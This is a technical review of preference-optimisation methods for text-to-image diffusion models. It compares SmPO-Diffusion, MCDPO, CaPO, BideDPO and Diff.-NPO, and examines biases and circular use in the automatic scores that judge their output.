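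Other results suggest that random noise is not the main obstacle. Supervised fine-tuning on the winners also uses forward noising, yet it scored well above Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so the model can learn from these images despite random noise. Fu and colleagues kept forward noising and only gave the loser less weight. This raised PickScore by 0.43 on the same test prompts, nearly as much as InPO did when it started from the original model. In the more controlled comparisons by Li and colleagues and in the PNAPO paper, changing only the noise had a small effect.

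Forward noising probably slows training, but the evidence does not show that it matters more than the way Diffusion-DPO treats losing images. A fair test would train InPO and Diffusion-DPO from the same model, with the same labels, and compare their scores after equal computing time. It should also include a version of Diffusion-DPO that averages the errors over several random draws before computing each pair's loss. InPO's ten inversion steps roughly double the computing time of an update, which would be enough for about two draws per image. If averaging worked as well as inversion in the same computing time, the benefit would come from less variable updates and not from following the model's own path.

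## What the experiments show and what their scores measure

SmPO-Diffusion combines soft labels with inversion and one renoising step. In *Smoothed Preference Optimization* (2025), Lu and colleagues used it to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on Pick-a-Pic v2. They generated images for the 3,200 HPSv2 test prompts and compared methods on five automatic scores, then repeated the comparison on Pick-a-Pic prompts and ran a small user study. The baselines were supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images, Diffusion-DPO, MaPO (which has no reference model) and Diffusion-KTO, which needs only a good-or-bad judgment of each image rather than a comparison of two.

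The table shows the median scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 before and after tuning, with untuned SDXL for comparison.

| Score | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With SmPO-Diffusion | Untuned SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 20.83 | 22.08 | 22.75 |
| HPSv2.1 | 23.61 | 29.31 | 28.45 |
| ImageReward | −0.078 | 0.885 | 0.881 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.390 | 5.831 | 6.114 |
| CLIP score | 34.71 | 37.19 | 38.36 |

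All five scores rose, though the paper's text gives the improvement on HPSv2.1 as 4.7 and its table gives 5.70. The tuned model scores higher than untuned SDXL on HPSv2.1 and about the same on ImageReward, although SDXL's denoising network is three times as large. In a user study by SDXL's developers, people chose SDXL more than four times as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5. If these two scores are a good guide to what people like, people should no longer prefer SDXL to the tuned model. A blind comparison of the two would be an easy way to check.

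Training took about a fifth of Diffusion-DPO's computing time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and less than a sixth on SDXL, if the reported hours come from comparable hardware.

### What each component added

Lu and colleagues also added the parts of the method to Diffusion-DPO one at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Version | HPSv2.1 | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 25.11 | |
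| With inversion | 28.71 | +3.60 |
| With inversion and renoising | 29.01 | +0.30 |
| With inversion, renoising and smoothing | 29.31 | +0.30 |

Inversion accounts for 86% of the gain over Diffusion-DPO on this score. Smoothing, the part of the method that addresses varied preferences, accounts for about 7%. Smoothing's share was larger on the other four scores, but still less than a third: 15% on the aesthetic score, 16% on ImageReward, 27% on PickScore and 29% on the CLIP score.

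These shares depend on the order in which Lu and colleagues added the parts. The PNAPO experiments on FLUX show how much the order can matter. Giving clear pairs more weight raised HPSv2.1 by 0.12 when training used random noise and by 0.63 when it used the stored noise. If smoothing and inversion interact in the same way, adding smoothing last made it look more useful than adding it first would have. Running all the combinations, including smoothing without inversion, would show whether they do.

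As with InPO, the large contribution from inversion may come mostly from avoiding whatever damage Diffusion-DPO does on this model. Supervised fine-tuning, which involves no inversion, scored 28.60 on the same model, 83% of the way from Diffusion-DPO's score to the full method's. SDXL would be a better model for this ablation, because fine-tuning on the winners makes SDXL worse and so could not explain an improvement.

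### Using PickScore for both training and testing

PickScore determines which image in each training pair is the winner and how much the pair counts, and it is also used to score the finished model. A rise in PickScore shows that training worked as intended, but it is weak evidence that people would like the images more. If PickScore is biased, training can transfer the bias to the image generator, and the test will then count it as an improvement.

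Lu and colleagues' results show the size of this effect. Smoothing raised PickScore by 0.21 when PickScore supplied the labels, but not at all when HPSv2.1 did. But PickScore's labels also raised HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, which were not used in that training run, so some of the improvement carries over to other scores.

Agreement among several scores is reassuring only if the scores have different faults. PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward all learned from people's choices between generated images, so they may share some faults. The CLIP score and the LAION aesthetic score are more independent, but *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* excludes them from its evaluation because they are only indirect proxies for preference. The CLIP score, for example, can miss poor realism or composition.

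### Typical images and attractive faces

*Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) tests whether automatic scores favour familiar-looking images over correct ones. Each prompt combines a broad term, such as "animal", with one easily checked detail. One prompt describes an animal by a pond with a single small branch behind it. The correct image shows a cockroach and one branch, while the other shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong.

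Six annotators judged 900 such pairs. The table shows the share of pairs in which the majority of annotators, or the automatic score, favoured the correct image. Random choices would be right half the time.

| Judge | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 91% | 86% | 82% |
| ImageReward | 52% | 48% | 62% |
| HPSv2 | 25% | 38% | 38% |
| PickScore | 32% | 34% | 31% |
| CLIP score | 25% | 28% | 32% |

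PickScore scored the wrong image at least as high as the correct one about two-thirds of the time. Image quality probably doesn't explain this, since two quality measures rated the correct and incorrect images almost equally. ImageReward did best of the four, perhaps because of its training data. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) notes that ImageReward's annotators rated how well images matched their prompts, and that its scores emphasise this match more than PickScore's do.

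This is a slightly unfair test of PickScore and HPSv2, because the annotators chose the image that matched the prompt better, whereas these scores estimate which image people would like. Someone who asks for an animal by a pond might well prefer the cat, regardless of the number of branches. But papers on preference tuning often present a higher PickScore as evidence that images are better in general, and these results show that the score can rise while images follow their prompts less closely. It may also rise when a model draws fewer unusual subjects, which matters for users with unusual tastes.

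Some reward models also give higher scores to more attractive faces. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) used an image editor to change 40 attributes of 100 face images, one at a time, and measured how strongly each change correlated with the score. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute for both PickScore (0.64) and HPSv2.1 (0.68). The correlation was only 0.30 for ImageReward, and attractiveness was not among the top five attributes for the CLIP and LAION aesthetic scores. In ordinary faces from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where many other things vary too, the correlation was much weaker, at 0.13 for PickScore and 0.24 for HPSv2.1.

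The reward models probably learned this from people. Mannering and colleagues asked 47 participants to rank sets of four faces and told them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. Among the real photographs, participants tended to rank faces they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Whether this is a bias is debatable. If a score is supposed to predict what people choose, it should reflect their preference for attractive faces. That preference becomes a fault in the score when researchers use it to compare how well two models generate images, or when a user wants an ordinary face.

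In another experiment, Mannering and colleagues raised the HPSv2.1 score of images that the PixArt-α model generated for the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise to raise a chosen score and leaves the image generator unchanged. As the HPSv2.1 score rose, the images moved further from the request, and their average predicted attractiveness went from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

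### Gender and race

Lu and colleagues attribute the overly feminised figures that SmPO-Diffusion can generate to stereotypes in Pick-a-Pic v2. Two of the 2026 papers suggest that the reward models may add to the problem. Mannering and colleagues found that tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 to raise its HPSv2.1 score made the faces it generated younger and more feminine.

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) also used ReNO in *Bias at the End of the Score*. When they raised PickScore, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male subjects. They also optimised images for prompts that did not mention race, starting from noise that would produce people of different races. Of the images that would have shown non-White people, a classifier labelled 89% as White after optimisation with HPS and 76% after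 optimisation with ImageReward.

These percentages don't carry over to SmPO-Diffusion, which uses PickScore only to label and weight existing images. ReNO optimizes for a score much more strongly. An effect in the same direction is still a concern, and none of the five scores in Lu and colleagues' evaluation would reveal it. A bias in PickScore or HPSv2.1 raises the scores of images that reflect it. Measuring the apparent gender, age and race of people in images generated from neutral prompts, before and after tuning, would show how large the effect is.

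### Other faults in the scores

Some faults in reward models affect images of any subject. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), a study of inpainting (filling in a missing part of a picture), found that PickScore and HPSv2 were biased on brightness, composition and colour. One inpainting model tuned with HPSv2 produced overly bright lighting, too much fine detail and unnaturally vivid colours. Averaging the choices of several reward models reduced the problem, but it cannot remove a fault that they all share. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that none of the widely used scores it examined penalised structural defects in the image, and that models trained on those scores kept producing them.

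Developers have begun to add other checks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model trained on about 5 million human votes over images from more than 100 generators. Even with that much data, the training combines the reward model's score with separate scores for including what the prompt asks for and for leaving out unwanted additions, plus a penalty for known ways of gaming the reward.

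### How people judged the images

In the SmPO-Diffusion user study, six participants compared images for 50 prompts and preferred SmPO-Diffusion's image 72% of the time. If everyone judged every prompt, there were 300 judgments, but six people's judgments of the same two images are not independent. Treating the 50 prompts as the sample gives a 95% confidence interval from about 60% to 84%. The preference is probably real for these six people, but six is too few to show how the wider public would choose or whether groups within it would choose differently.

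Human studies of similar methods suggest that score gains can exaggerate the improvement people notice. Kim and colleagues compared their method, DDSPO, with Diffusion-DPO on SDXL. The HPSv2 score was 29.08 for DDSPO and 28.55 for Diffusion-DPO, a gap more than 60 times as large as the variation of about 0.008 in each score when they regenerated the images from different random seeds. Yet people chose DDSPO's image in only 42.9% of judgments and Diffusion-DPO's in 36.0%, or about 54% to 46% excluding the remaining judgments. The researchers repeated only the image generation, not the training, so the test doesn't show how much the scores would change if they tuned the models again.

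Kim and colleagues also measured FID, the distance between generated images and a standard collection of photographs. It rose from 13.05 for the untuned model to 16.39 with DDSPO and 18.02 with Diffusion-DPO, and every other preference-tuned model in the test was also worse than the untuned one. This isn't necessarily bad, because many people who type prompts want illustrations, but it shows that tuning changes the images in ways the preference scores don't measure.

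### Training on photographs instead of preference labels

A preference label indicates only that one image is better than another. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out that both images may be poor, and show preferred images from Pick-a-Pic v2 that have visible defects and unnatural colours. They asked whether professional photographs could replace the labels.

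A program found the most eye-catching region of each photograph, and a weak inpainting model redrew it. The original was the winner in each pair and the altered copy was the loser. Training first moved the model towards the photographs and away from its own output, then ran ordinary Diffusion-DPO on 512 of these pairs. In the table, DeQA is an automatic measure of image quality.

| Model | Training pairs | PickScore | HPSv3 | DeQA |
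|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | none | 20.65 | 5.98 | 3.70 |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 from Pick-a-Pic | 21.03 | 6.80 | 3.78 |
| With photographs | 512 | 21.04 | 7.33 | 3.96 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 22.42 | 10.03 | 4.09 |
| With Diffusion-DPO | 851,000 from Pick-a-Pic | 22.70 | 10.79 | 3.96 |
| With photographs | 512 | 22.80 | 12.77 | 4.26 |

Training on 512 pairs that nobody had compared worked at least as well as training on 851,000 human choices. Either Diffusion-DPO learns very little from those choices, or the scores rise with general polish that a model can learn without human choices, and probably both are true.

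This study is also circular, because Chen and colleagues used PickScore to select the best 512 pairs and then reported PickScore. Without any selection, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored below Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (20.88) but still slightly above it on HPSv3 (6.91).

It is also unclear how much the photographs matter. When Chen and colleagues applied the same two stages to popular AI-generated images from the website Civitai, PickScore reached 21.57 and HPSv3 reached 8.67, both well above the results with photographs. These images may be better examples for this purpose, or the scores may favour their style.

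Dropping the labels removes the problem of people contradicting one another, but choosing photographs still involves taste. One of the filters keeps only images that are more colourful than average, which would exclude many that someone who prefers muted pictures would choose.

Chen and colleagues also ran a study with 18 participants and 60 prompts, in which people preferred the model tuned on photographs to the one tuned with Diffusion-DPO. It won on 9 of the 15 anime prompts. They counted a prompt as a win if most participants preferred the model's image, so a 10 to 8 vote counts the same as a unanimous one. This is a reasonable way to rank two models, but it discards the disagreement that smoothing is supposed to address.

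### Later tests and online methods

Independent tests seem to have covered InPO, the predecessor of SmPO-Diffusion, but not SmPO-Diffusion itself. *Geometry-Aware Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that its method beats both InPO and Diffusion-KTO. *ToPO* (2026) compared several methods on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and found InPO far ahead of Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but almost level with it on SDXL. Lu and colleagues had also found a small lead for InPO on SDXL. These results make an independent test of SmPO-Diffusion on SDXL more important.

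A test that compares losses should give every method the same starting point. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* included as baselines both the usual versions of Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO and versions that started from a model already fine-tuned on the same high-quality examples. Without that control, a method can seem to have a better loss when its advantage came only from earlier fine-tuning.

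All of these methods except the last learn mainly from a fixed set of images. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, reports that large companies have adopted many variants of GRPO, the online approach that scores groups of newly generated images during training. Qwen-Image and JoyAI-Image both use one. Online training avoids a mismatch in Diffusion-DPO, where the training images come from other models and the tuned model's own output drifts further from them. Yang (2026) blames this mismatch for some of Diffusion-DPO's instability and lists the symptoms as a loss that rises again, results that get worse late in training, and high sensitivity to β.

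There does not yet seem to be a direct comparison between SmPO-Diffusion and a GRPO method with the same model, reward model and computing time. PickScore would be a poor measure for one, because an online method can keep generating images until it finds what raises the score, and so can exploit the score's faults more thoroughly than a method limited to existing pairs. Chen and colleagues observed that one such online method, Flow-GRPO, raised preference scores but made the images more uniform in style. A fair comparison would use human judges and also measure how varied the images are.

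### Testing whether different people benefit

Lu and colleagues argue for smoothing because preferences vary between individuals, and they mention differences between cultures and regions. But all their automatic results are typical scores across prompts, and the main user-study figure combines all participants. None of the tests shows whether people with different tastes are each better off.

A pooled win rate can be high even when one group of users is worse off. Suppose 80% of users choose the tuned model's image over the old model's 80% of the time, while the other 20% choose it only 40% of the time. The overall win rate is 72%, the same as in the SmPO-Diffusion study, even though a fifth of users choose the old model's image more often.

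To find out, researchers need to know which choices came from the same person. Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers would let them divide the data by user instead of by prompt. They could then train on some users' choices and test on other users' choices, which would show whether the benefits extend beyond the most active users. They could also group the test users by region or taste. If they group by taste, they should use a separate set of choices to form the groups, because otherwise chance patterns in the test data would look like real differences.

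The test would also have to isolate the effect of smoothing by comparing two models that share the same training images, winners and inversion method, and differ only in whether they use soft labels as weights. Each participant would compare the two models' images with each other and with the untuned model's, without knowing which model made which image. Detecting a 60% win rate within one group would take about 260 independent choices, and a 55% win rate about 1,050. The test would need more than that, since choices by the same person are not independent.

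If smoothing protects less common tastes, members of the smaller group should prefer the smoothed model's images to the unsmoothed model's more than half the time. If smoothing mainly moves the model towards what PickScore predicts for the average user, they should prefer them less than half the time, even as its overall win rate rises.

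## Training on several qualities when no single score ranks the images

Suppose someone types "a red bicycle against a blue door" and sees two images. The first matches the prompt but has dull light. The second is much more attractive, but its door is green. The person picks the first. Diffusion-DPO then trains the model to denoise the first image better and the second worse, which teaches it to follow prompts more closely but also to produce duller light. This pair is a reward conflict, meaning that the overall winner is worse on some particular quality. A soft label can reduce the pair's weight, but it can't teach the model to follow the prompt without also teaching it to produce duller light.

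### A weighted sum of two qualities

A single Bradley–Terry score has to combine all the qualities that matter to someone. For example, one person's score might be 0.7 times prompt match plus 0.3 times attractiveness.

| Image | Prompt match | Attractiveness | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (winner) | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Second (loser) | 1 | 2 | 1.3 |

The gap is 1.1, so the person should pick the first image about 75% of the time. The label records only which image won, and training on it makes images less attractive even though this person likes attractive images.

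Other pairs can correct the mistake. When two images match the prompt equally well, a two-point lead in attractiveness gives a score gap of 0.6, so the more attractive image wins 65% of the time. With enough pairs, a network that recognises both qualities could learn both weights. Reward conflicts make learning slower and noisier, but they don't have to cause permanent errors.

In *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the correlation between human choices in Pick-a-Pic v2 and four automatic scores. It was 0.26 for PickScore, 0.13 for the CLIP score, 0.10 for HPSv2 and 0.01 for the LAION aesthetic score. The last figure means that human choices are unrelated to the aesthetic score, not opposed to it, although the researchers interpret it as evidence of reward conflict. The chosen image has the lower aesthetic score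 in about half of the pairs and the higher score in the rest, so their effects on attractiveness should largely cancel.

The results for Diffusion-DPO fit this reading. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, 65% of its images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 49% with SDXL had a higher aesthetic score than the untuned model's images.

The harm is clearer when training rewards only one quality. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) tuned SDXL with DPO on image pairs selected using VILA, another aesthetic score. The tuned model beat the original 81.8% of the time on VILA but only 46.4% on VQAscore, which uses a vision-language model to check whether an image matches its prompt.

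### A separate outcome for each quality

Jang and colleagues' method, Multi-reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), tells the network which image won on each quality. Training works as follows:

1. Compare the two images on five measures: the recorded human choice, PickScore, HPSv2, the CLIP score and the LAION aesthetic score. For each measure, record a win (+1), a loss (−1) or a tie (0) for the first image.
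2. Write the outcomes as words, such as "win tie", and pass them through the text encoder. New layers in the denoising network combine the result with the noisy image and the prompt.
3. Train only the new layers at first, using the ordinary denoising loss, so that the network learns what the outcomes mean.
4. Train the whole network with a preference loss that uses each pair in both orders.

Let o be the list of outcomes from the first image's point of view, and −o the same list with wins and losses swapped. Let h(o) be the margin in favour of the first image when the network receives o. The loss in the December 2025 version of the paper is

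L = −log σ(h(o) − h(−o))

For the bicycle images, the network should favour the first image when given "match: win, attractiveness: lose" and the second when given "match: lose, attractiveness: win". It can then associate dull light with losing on attractiveness. After training, a user can ask for a win on both qualities, a combination that neither image had.

If the network ignores the outcomes, h(o) and h(−o) are equal and the loss stays at ln 2, or about 0.69. If the two margins are 1.5 and −1.5, the loss is 0.05. The network can therefore lower the loss only by responding to the outcomes.

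The reference model also drops out of this formula, because both margins subtract the same reference term, provided they use the same noisy images. β still limits how far apart the predictions for o and −o need to move, but the loss doesn't penalise drift that affects both. Only the low learning rate and the short training run of about 500 updates limit that drift.

Jang and colleagues derive the method from a Bradley–Terry model that reverses the sign of every quality on which the overall winner lost. For the bicycle images, this raises the gap from 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1 to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7 and the predicted probability from 75% to 85%. The person would still choose the first image only 75% of the time. The 85% measures how well the network can tell the images apart when it knows the outcomes, not how much anyone likes them.

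Some qualities are easier to learn than others. Once the network can confidently separate two images by attractiveness, the gradient factor shrinks and the network learns little about prompt match from that pair. MCDPO therefore replaces some entries with ties at random. It replaces the CLIP entry 15% of the time and most other automatic entries 20% of the time, but always keeps the human choice. Without this replacement, the win rate on the aesthetic score rose from 92% to 96%, but the win rate on the CLIP score fell from 58% to 49%.

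### Comparing methods on the same number of pairs

In one experiment, each method trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 18% of Pick-a-Pic v2. The table shows how often the tuned model's images beat the original model's, averaged over six automatic scores.

| Method | Training pairs | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | Random sample | 66.7% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Conflict-free pairs only | 78.7% |
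| MCDPO | Random sample | 81.1% |
| Diffusion-DPO | Conflicting pairs only | 59.0% |
| MCDPO | Conflicting pairs only | 77.0% |

MCDPO's six individual scores actually average 81.4%. The figure for Diffusion-DPO on a random sample is the same as the one Jang and colleagues give for the publicly released model, which was trained on the whole dataset. That row may therefore not come from a run that used the same amount of data as the others.

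The best evidence for MCDPO is its 18-point lead when both methods trained on conflicting pairs. Its lead over filtering is much smaller. Filtering keeps only the pairs on which all five measures agree, which discards 82% of the data, but it still achieves most of MCDPO's improvement over plain DPO. Besides conflicts, filtering probably also removes many careless choices and near-ties.

Four of the six test scores also supplied MCDPO's training labels. The other two were ImageReward and MPS, a reward model from the research that collected separate judgments of attractiveness and prompt match. On ImageReward, MCDPO's win rate was 82.9%, against 79.2% for filtering, but the two methods were almost equal on MPS, at 76.7% and 76.6%. On the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, filtering did best with 62.8%, and MCDPO's 57.6% was slightly below plain DPO's 57.8%. MCDPO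 was therefore weaker at matching the prompt than its high average implies.

Discarding data does less harm when the dataset is large. In Pick-a-Pic v2, keeping only 18% of the pairs still leaves more than 150,000. MCDPO would have a clearer advantage on a small dataset, or with so many qualities that almost every pair had a conflict.

MCDPO also starts with a supervised stage. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, this stage alone reached 75.4% on Pick-a-Pic prompts, well above plain DPO. On SDXL, it reached 55.3%, compared with 64.0% for Diffusion-DPO and 70.7% for the full method. The preference loss therefore contributes much more on SDXL.

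Human evaluators ranked images from five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 100 prompts. MCDPO had the best average rank, 2.14, compared with 3.28 for Diffusion-DPO and 3.70 for the original model. The paper also reports that MCDPO came first 46.5% of the time, but the first-place shares it gives for the five models add up to only 79%.

Four of MCDPO's five outcomes come from automatic scores, and nobody asked the person comparing the images which was more attractive. Most of the conflicts are therefore between two scores, or between a score and the person's choice. Reversing 20% of the entries at random lowered the average win rate only to 80.7%, but this does not test the effect of systematic faults in reward models, such as PickScore's bias toward typical images. Datasets in which people judge each quality separately would provide better labels. Even then, using a single outcome for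 attractiveness assumes that people agree about what is attractive.

### Steering the finished model

When generating an image, MCDPO uses a form of classifier-free guidance that amplifies the difference between two predictions, one given the prompt and wins, and the other given losses and no prompt. A user can ask for wins on some qualities and leave the others as ties. In the table, each row adds one quality to those in the row above.

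| Quality added | Aesthetic win rate | CLIP win rate | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choice | 79.0% | 55.2% | 74.0% |
| PickScore | 81.5% | 57.2% | 76.5% |
| Aesthetic score | 94.8% | 49.1% | 79.1% |
| HPSv2 | 94.7% | 52.0% | 81.2% |
| CLIP score | 91.9% | 57.6% | 81.5% |

Asking for attractiveness lowered the match to the prompt, and asking for a higher CLIP score restored it. Jang and colleagues also changed the emphasis between the two qualities during generation, which raised the CLIP win rate to 59.6% without changing the average.

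The model's controls for different qualities overlap considerably, although the paper describes the qualities as disentangled. The CLIP win rate was 59.0% whether the model was asked only for a higher CLIP score or only for a higher HPSv2 score. When judging pairs of images, the model was right between 55% and 66% of the time, depending on the quality, compared with 50% for guessing.

Steering also accounts for some of MCDPO's lead over plain DPO, which cannot be steered this way. In a test that separated the outcome guidance from the prompt guidance, raising the outcome guidance from 1 to 3 increased the average win rate from 74.5% to 79.1%, and raising it further to 7.5 increased the win rate only to 79.8%.

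### Selecting pairs and merging models

Choosing the training pairs more carefully is another way to handle several qualities. Lee and colleagues' method, calibrated preference optimisation (CaPO), generates 16 images for each of 100,000 prompts and uses reward models to score them for overall preference (with MPS), prompt match and attractiveness. It needs no human labels beyond those used to train the reward models.

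Since the three scores have different scales, CaPO converts each one into an estimated win rate against the other images for the same prompt:

R(x_i) = average over the other images x_j of σ(r(x_i) − r(x_j))

If three images score 22, 21 and 20, their calibrated scores are 0.81, 0.50 and 0.19. All calibrated scores lie between 0 and 1, so a score whose original range is wide can't outweigh the others.

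CaPO then looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of images that no other image beats or equals on every quality. The table gives an example with two qualities.

| Image | Prompt match | Attractiveness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.50 |

B is better than C on both qualities. No image is better than A, B or D on both qualities, so any of these three can be a winner, and C is the loser. Choosing by the average alone would always make B the winner.

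In the example, CaPO can pair A as the winner with C even though C is more attractive, so Jang and colleagues are not quite right to describe it as keeping only winners that are better in every respect. CaPO trains the margin to match the difference between the two averages, here 0.20, so a conflict between qualities at least lowers the target.

Lee and colleagues compared this selection with two alternatives. One added the calibrated scores, and the other trained a separate model for each score and merged their parameters. The table shows each method's win rate over the original SDXL when all three used the CaPO loss.

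| Way of combining qualities | MPS | VILA |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the scores | 61.2% | 75.0% |
| Merging separate models | 59.4% | 77.6% |
| Selecting from the frontier | 61.2% | 79.2% |

Frontier selection helped on VILA but not on MPS. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the merged model scored slightly higher on MPS, 59.4% against 59.0%. The weighting of noise levels mattered more. Giving every level the same weight lowered SDXL's win rates to 56.5% on MPS and 70.8% on VILA.

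Merging did badly in Jang and colleagues' tests. Their merged DPO model had an average win rate of 63.8%, or 65.5% if one averages its six scores, and both figures are below plain DPO's. Each model in a merge still trains on pairs that may conflict on qualities it isn't trained for. But merging, like steering, lets developers change the balance between qualities without retraining.

### When the prompt conflicts with another input

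Some image generators also take a guide image, such as a depth map showing how far away each part of the scene should be. If the prompt asks for a candle but the depth map has the shape of a lamp, the model may follow the map and ignore the prompt.

*BideDPO* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes two preference pairs for each case. In one, both images follow the guide image but only the winner follows the prompt. In the other, both follow the prompt but the winner follows the guide image more closely. Each pair has its own DPO loss, and the larger loss gets more weight. If the losses are 0.6 and 0.2, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

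They tested this on Union-Pro2, an add-on that lets FLUX use guide images. A vision-language model judged whether each image matched the prompt, and the depth error measured how far the image departed from the depth map.

| Training | Prompt success | Depth error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 177 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 262 |
| Plain DPO | 71% | 168 |
| Prompt pairs only | 88% | 259 |
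| Depth pairs only | 59% | 154 |
| Both kinds of pair | 84% | 164 |

The plain DPO baseline used winners that followed both inputs and losers that followed neither, so its pairs contained no reward conflict. Teaching the model about each input separately still raised prompt success by 13 percentage points. Filtering out conflicts is therefore not always enough, because the easier quality can still dominate training when one image is better at both. MCDPO's random dropping addresses the same problem.

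Human judges found a similar difference, with prompt success of 64% for plain DPO and 84% for BideDPO. In a separate study, 30 participants preferred BideDPO's images to the original model's 64% of the time overall.

BideDPO's task is easier than training on Pick-a-Pic because its pipeline builds each pair to differ mainly in one respect, and both requirements are fairly easy to check. Pick-a-Pic records which image a person chose, without a second pair to show which quality decided the choice.

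### Preferences that run in a circle

Even people with perfectly consistent preferences can produce votes that no score can represent. Suppose three raters rank images A, B and C as follows:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose image A beats image B by two votes to one, B beats image C by two to one, and C beats A by two to one. No single score can match these results, because it would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A. Even with more labels, the Bradley–Terry model's best fit gives all three images the same score, so it predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of the real rates of 67% and 33%.

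This is the Condorcet paradox, which *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) explains in discussing how developers combine preferences from several people. It can also happen when one person compares images on three qualities and picks the image that wins on two of them. Replacing the three raters with prompt match, colour and composition gives the same cycle.

Knowing who made each choice would resolve the first case, since each rater has a clear favourite. In the second case, knowing which image won on each quality would explain the votes but not determine which image is best overall.

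### Treating preference as a game

Game theory offers a way to train a model without giving each image a score. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed it for language models. Two players each choose a generator, and a player's payoff is the chance that people prefer their generator's output to the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by switching to another generator.

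In the three-rater example, the equilibrium generator makes each image a third of the time. If the raters instead stand for groups containing 40%, 30% and 30% of users, A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The equilibrium then makes A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. A rival that always made A would win

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5

of its comparisons with this mixture. The same is true for B and C, so no rival has an advantage.

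Munos and colleagues argue that such mixtures reflect diverse preferences better than maximising a score does. In a similar example with three types of people, a tiny change in group sizes makes the score-maximising model switch entirely from one option to another, while the equilibrium changes only slightly.

But an equilibrium doesn't necessarily represent groups fairly. In the example, B is the favourite of 30% of users but makes up only 20% of the output. And if one image beats every rival and there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model, the equilibrium consists of that image alone. In the earlier example with vivid, muted and middling images, the middling image wins 54% of its comparisons with each of the others, so it would make up all of the output.

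### Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization

Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, applied this idea to image generation in May 2026. Their method, Diffusion Nash Preference Optimization (Diff.-NPO), starts from a game between two models, p_1 and p_2:

J(p_1, p_2) = P(p_1 beats p_2) − τ · KL(p_1 ‖ p_ref) + τ · KL(p_2 ‖ p_ref)

The first model is trained to maximise J and the second to minimise it. The setting τ controls how strongly each is penalised for moving away from the reference model.

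Training to beat the latest opponent could make the model swing from one strategy to another, as a rock-paper-scissors player might. Hu and colleagues therefore add a second penalty, η, for moving away from the previous version of the model. With ρ = τ/η, the ideal next model gives an image a probability proportional to

exp(P(image beats p_prev)/η) · p_ref^ρ · p_prev^(1−ρ)

They can't compute these win rates exactly, so they train on preference pairs with the Diffusion-DPO loss, changing only the reference errors. The new reference error is a blend:

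e_mix = ρ · e_ref + (1 − ρ) · e_prev

If ρ is 1, this is Diffusion-DPO on newly generated images. If ρ is 0, the model competes only with its previous version. Each training round has four steps:

1. Generate eight images for each prompt with the current model, using only ten sampling steps to save time.
2. Rank the eight images separately by PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward, the CLIP score and the LAION aesthetic score, then average the five ranks.
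3. Take the image with the best average rank as the winner and the one with the worst as the loser.
4. Update the model on these pairs, then blend the result with the previous version.

The table compares the method with online DPO, the version with ρ = 1. The figures are win rates against the original model, averaged across five automatic scores.

| Model and method | Pick-a-Pic prompts | PartiPrompts | HPSv2 prompts |
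|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, online DPO | 74.8% | 71.1% | 75.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, Diff.-NPO | 78.5% | 72.6% | 78.9% |
| SDXL, online DPO | 74.2% | 72.0% | 75.2% |
| SDXL, Diff.-NPO | 77.7% | 77.0% | 77.3% |

Diff.-NPO had the best result in every column, but the five test scores were also used to rank the training images. The best value of ρ was 1/2. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic prompts, ImageReward was 0.81 at ρ = 1/9, 0.89 at ρ = 1/2 and 0.69 at ρ = 1.

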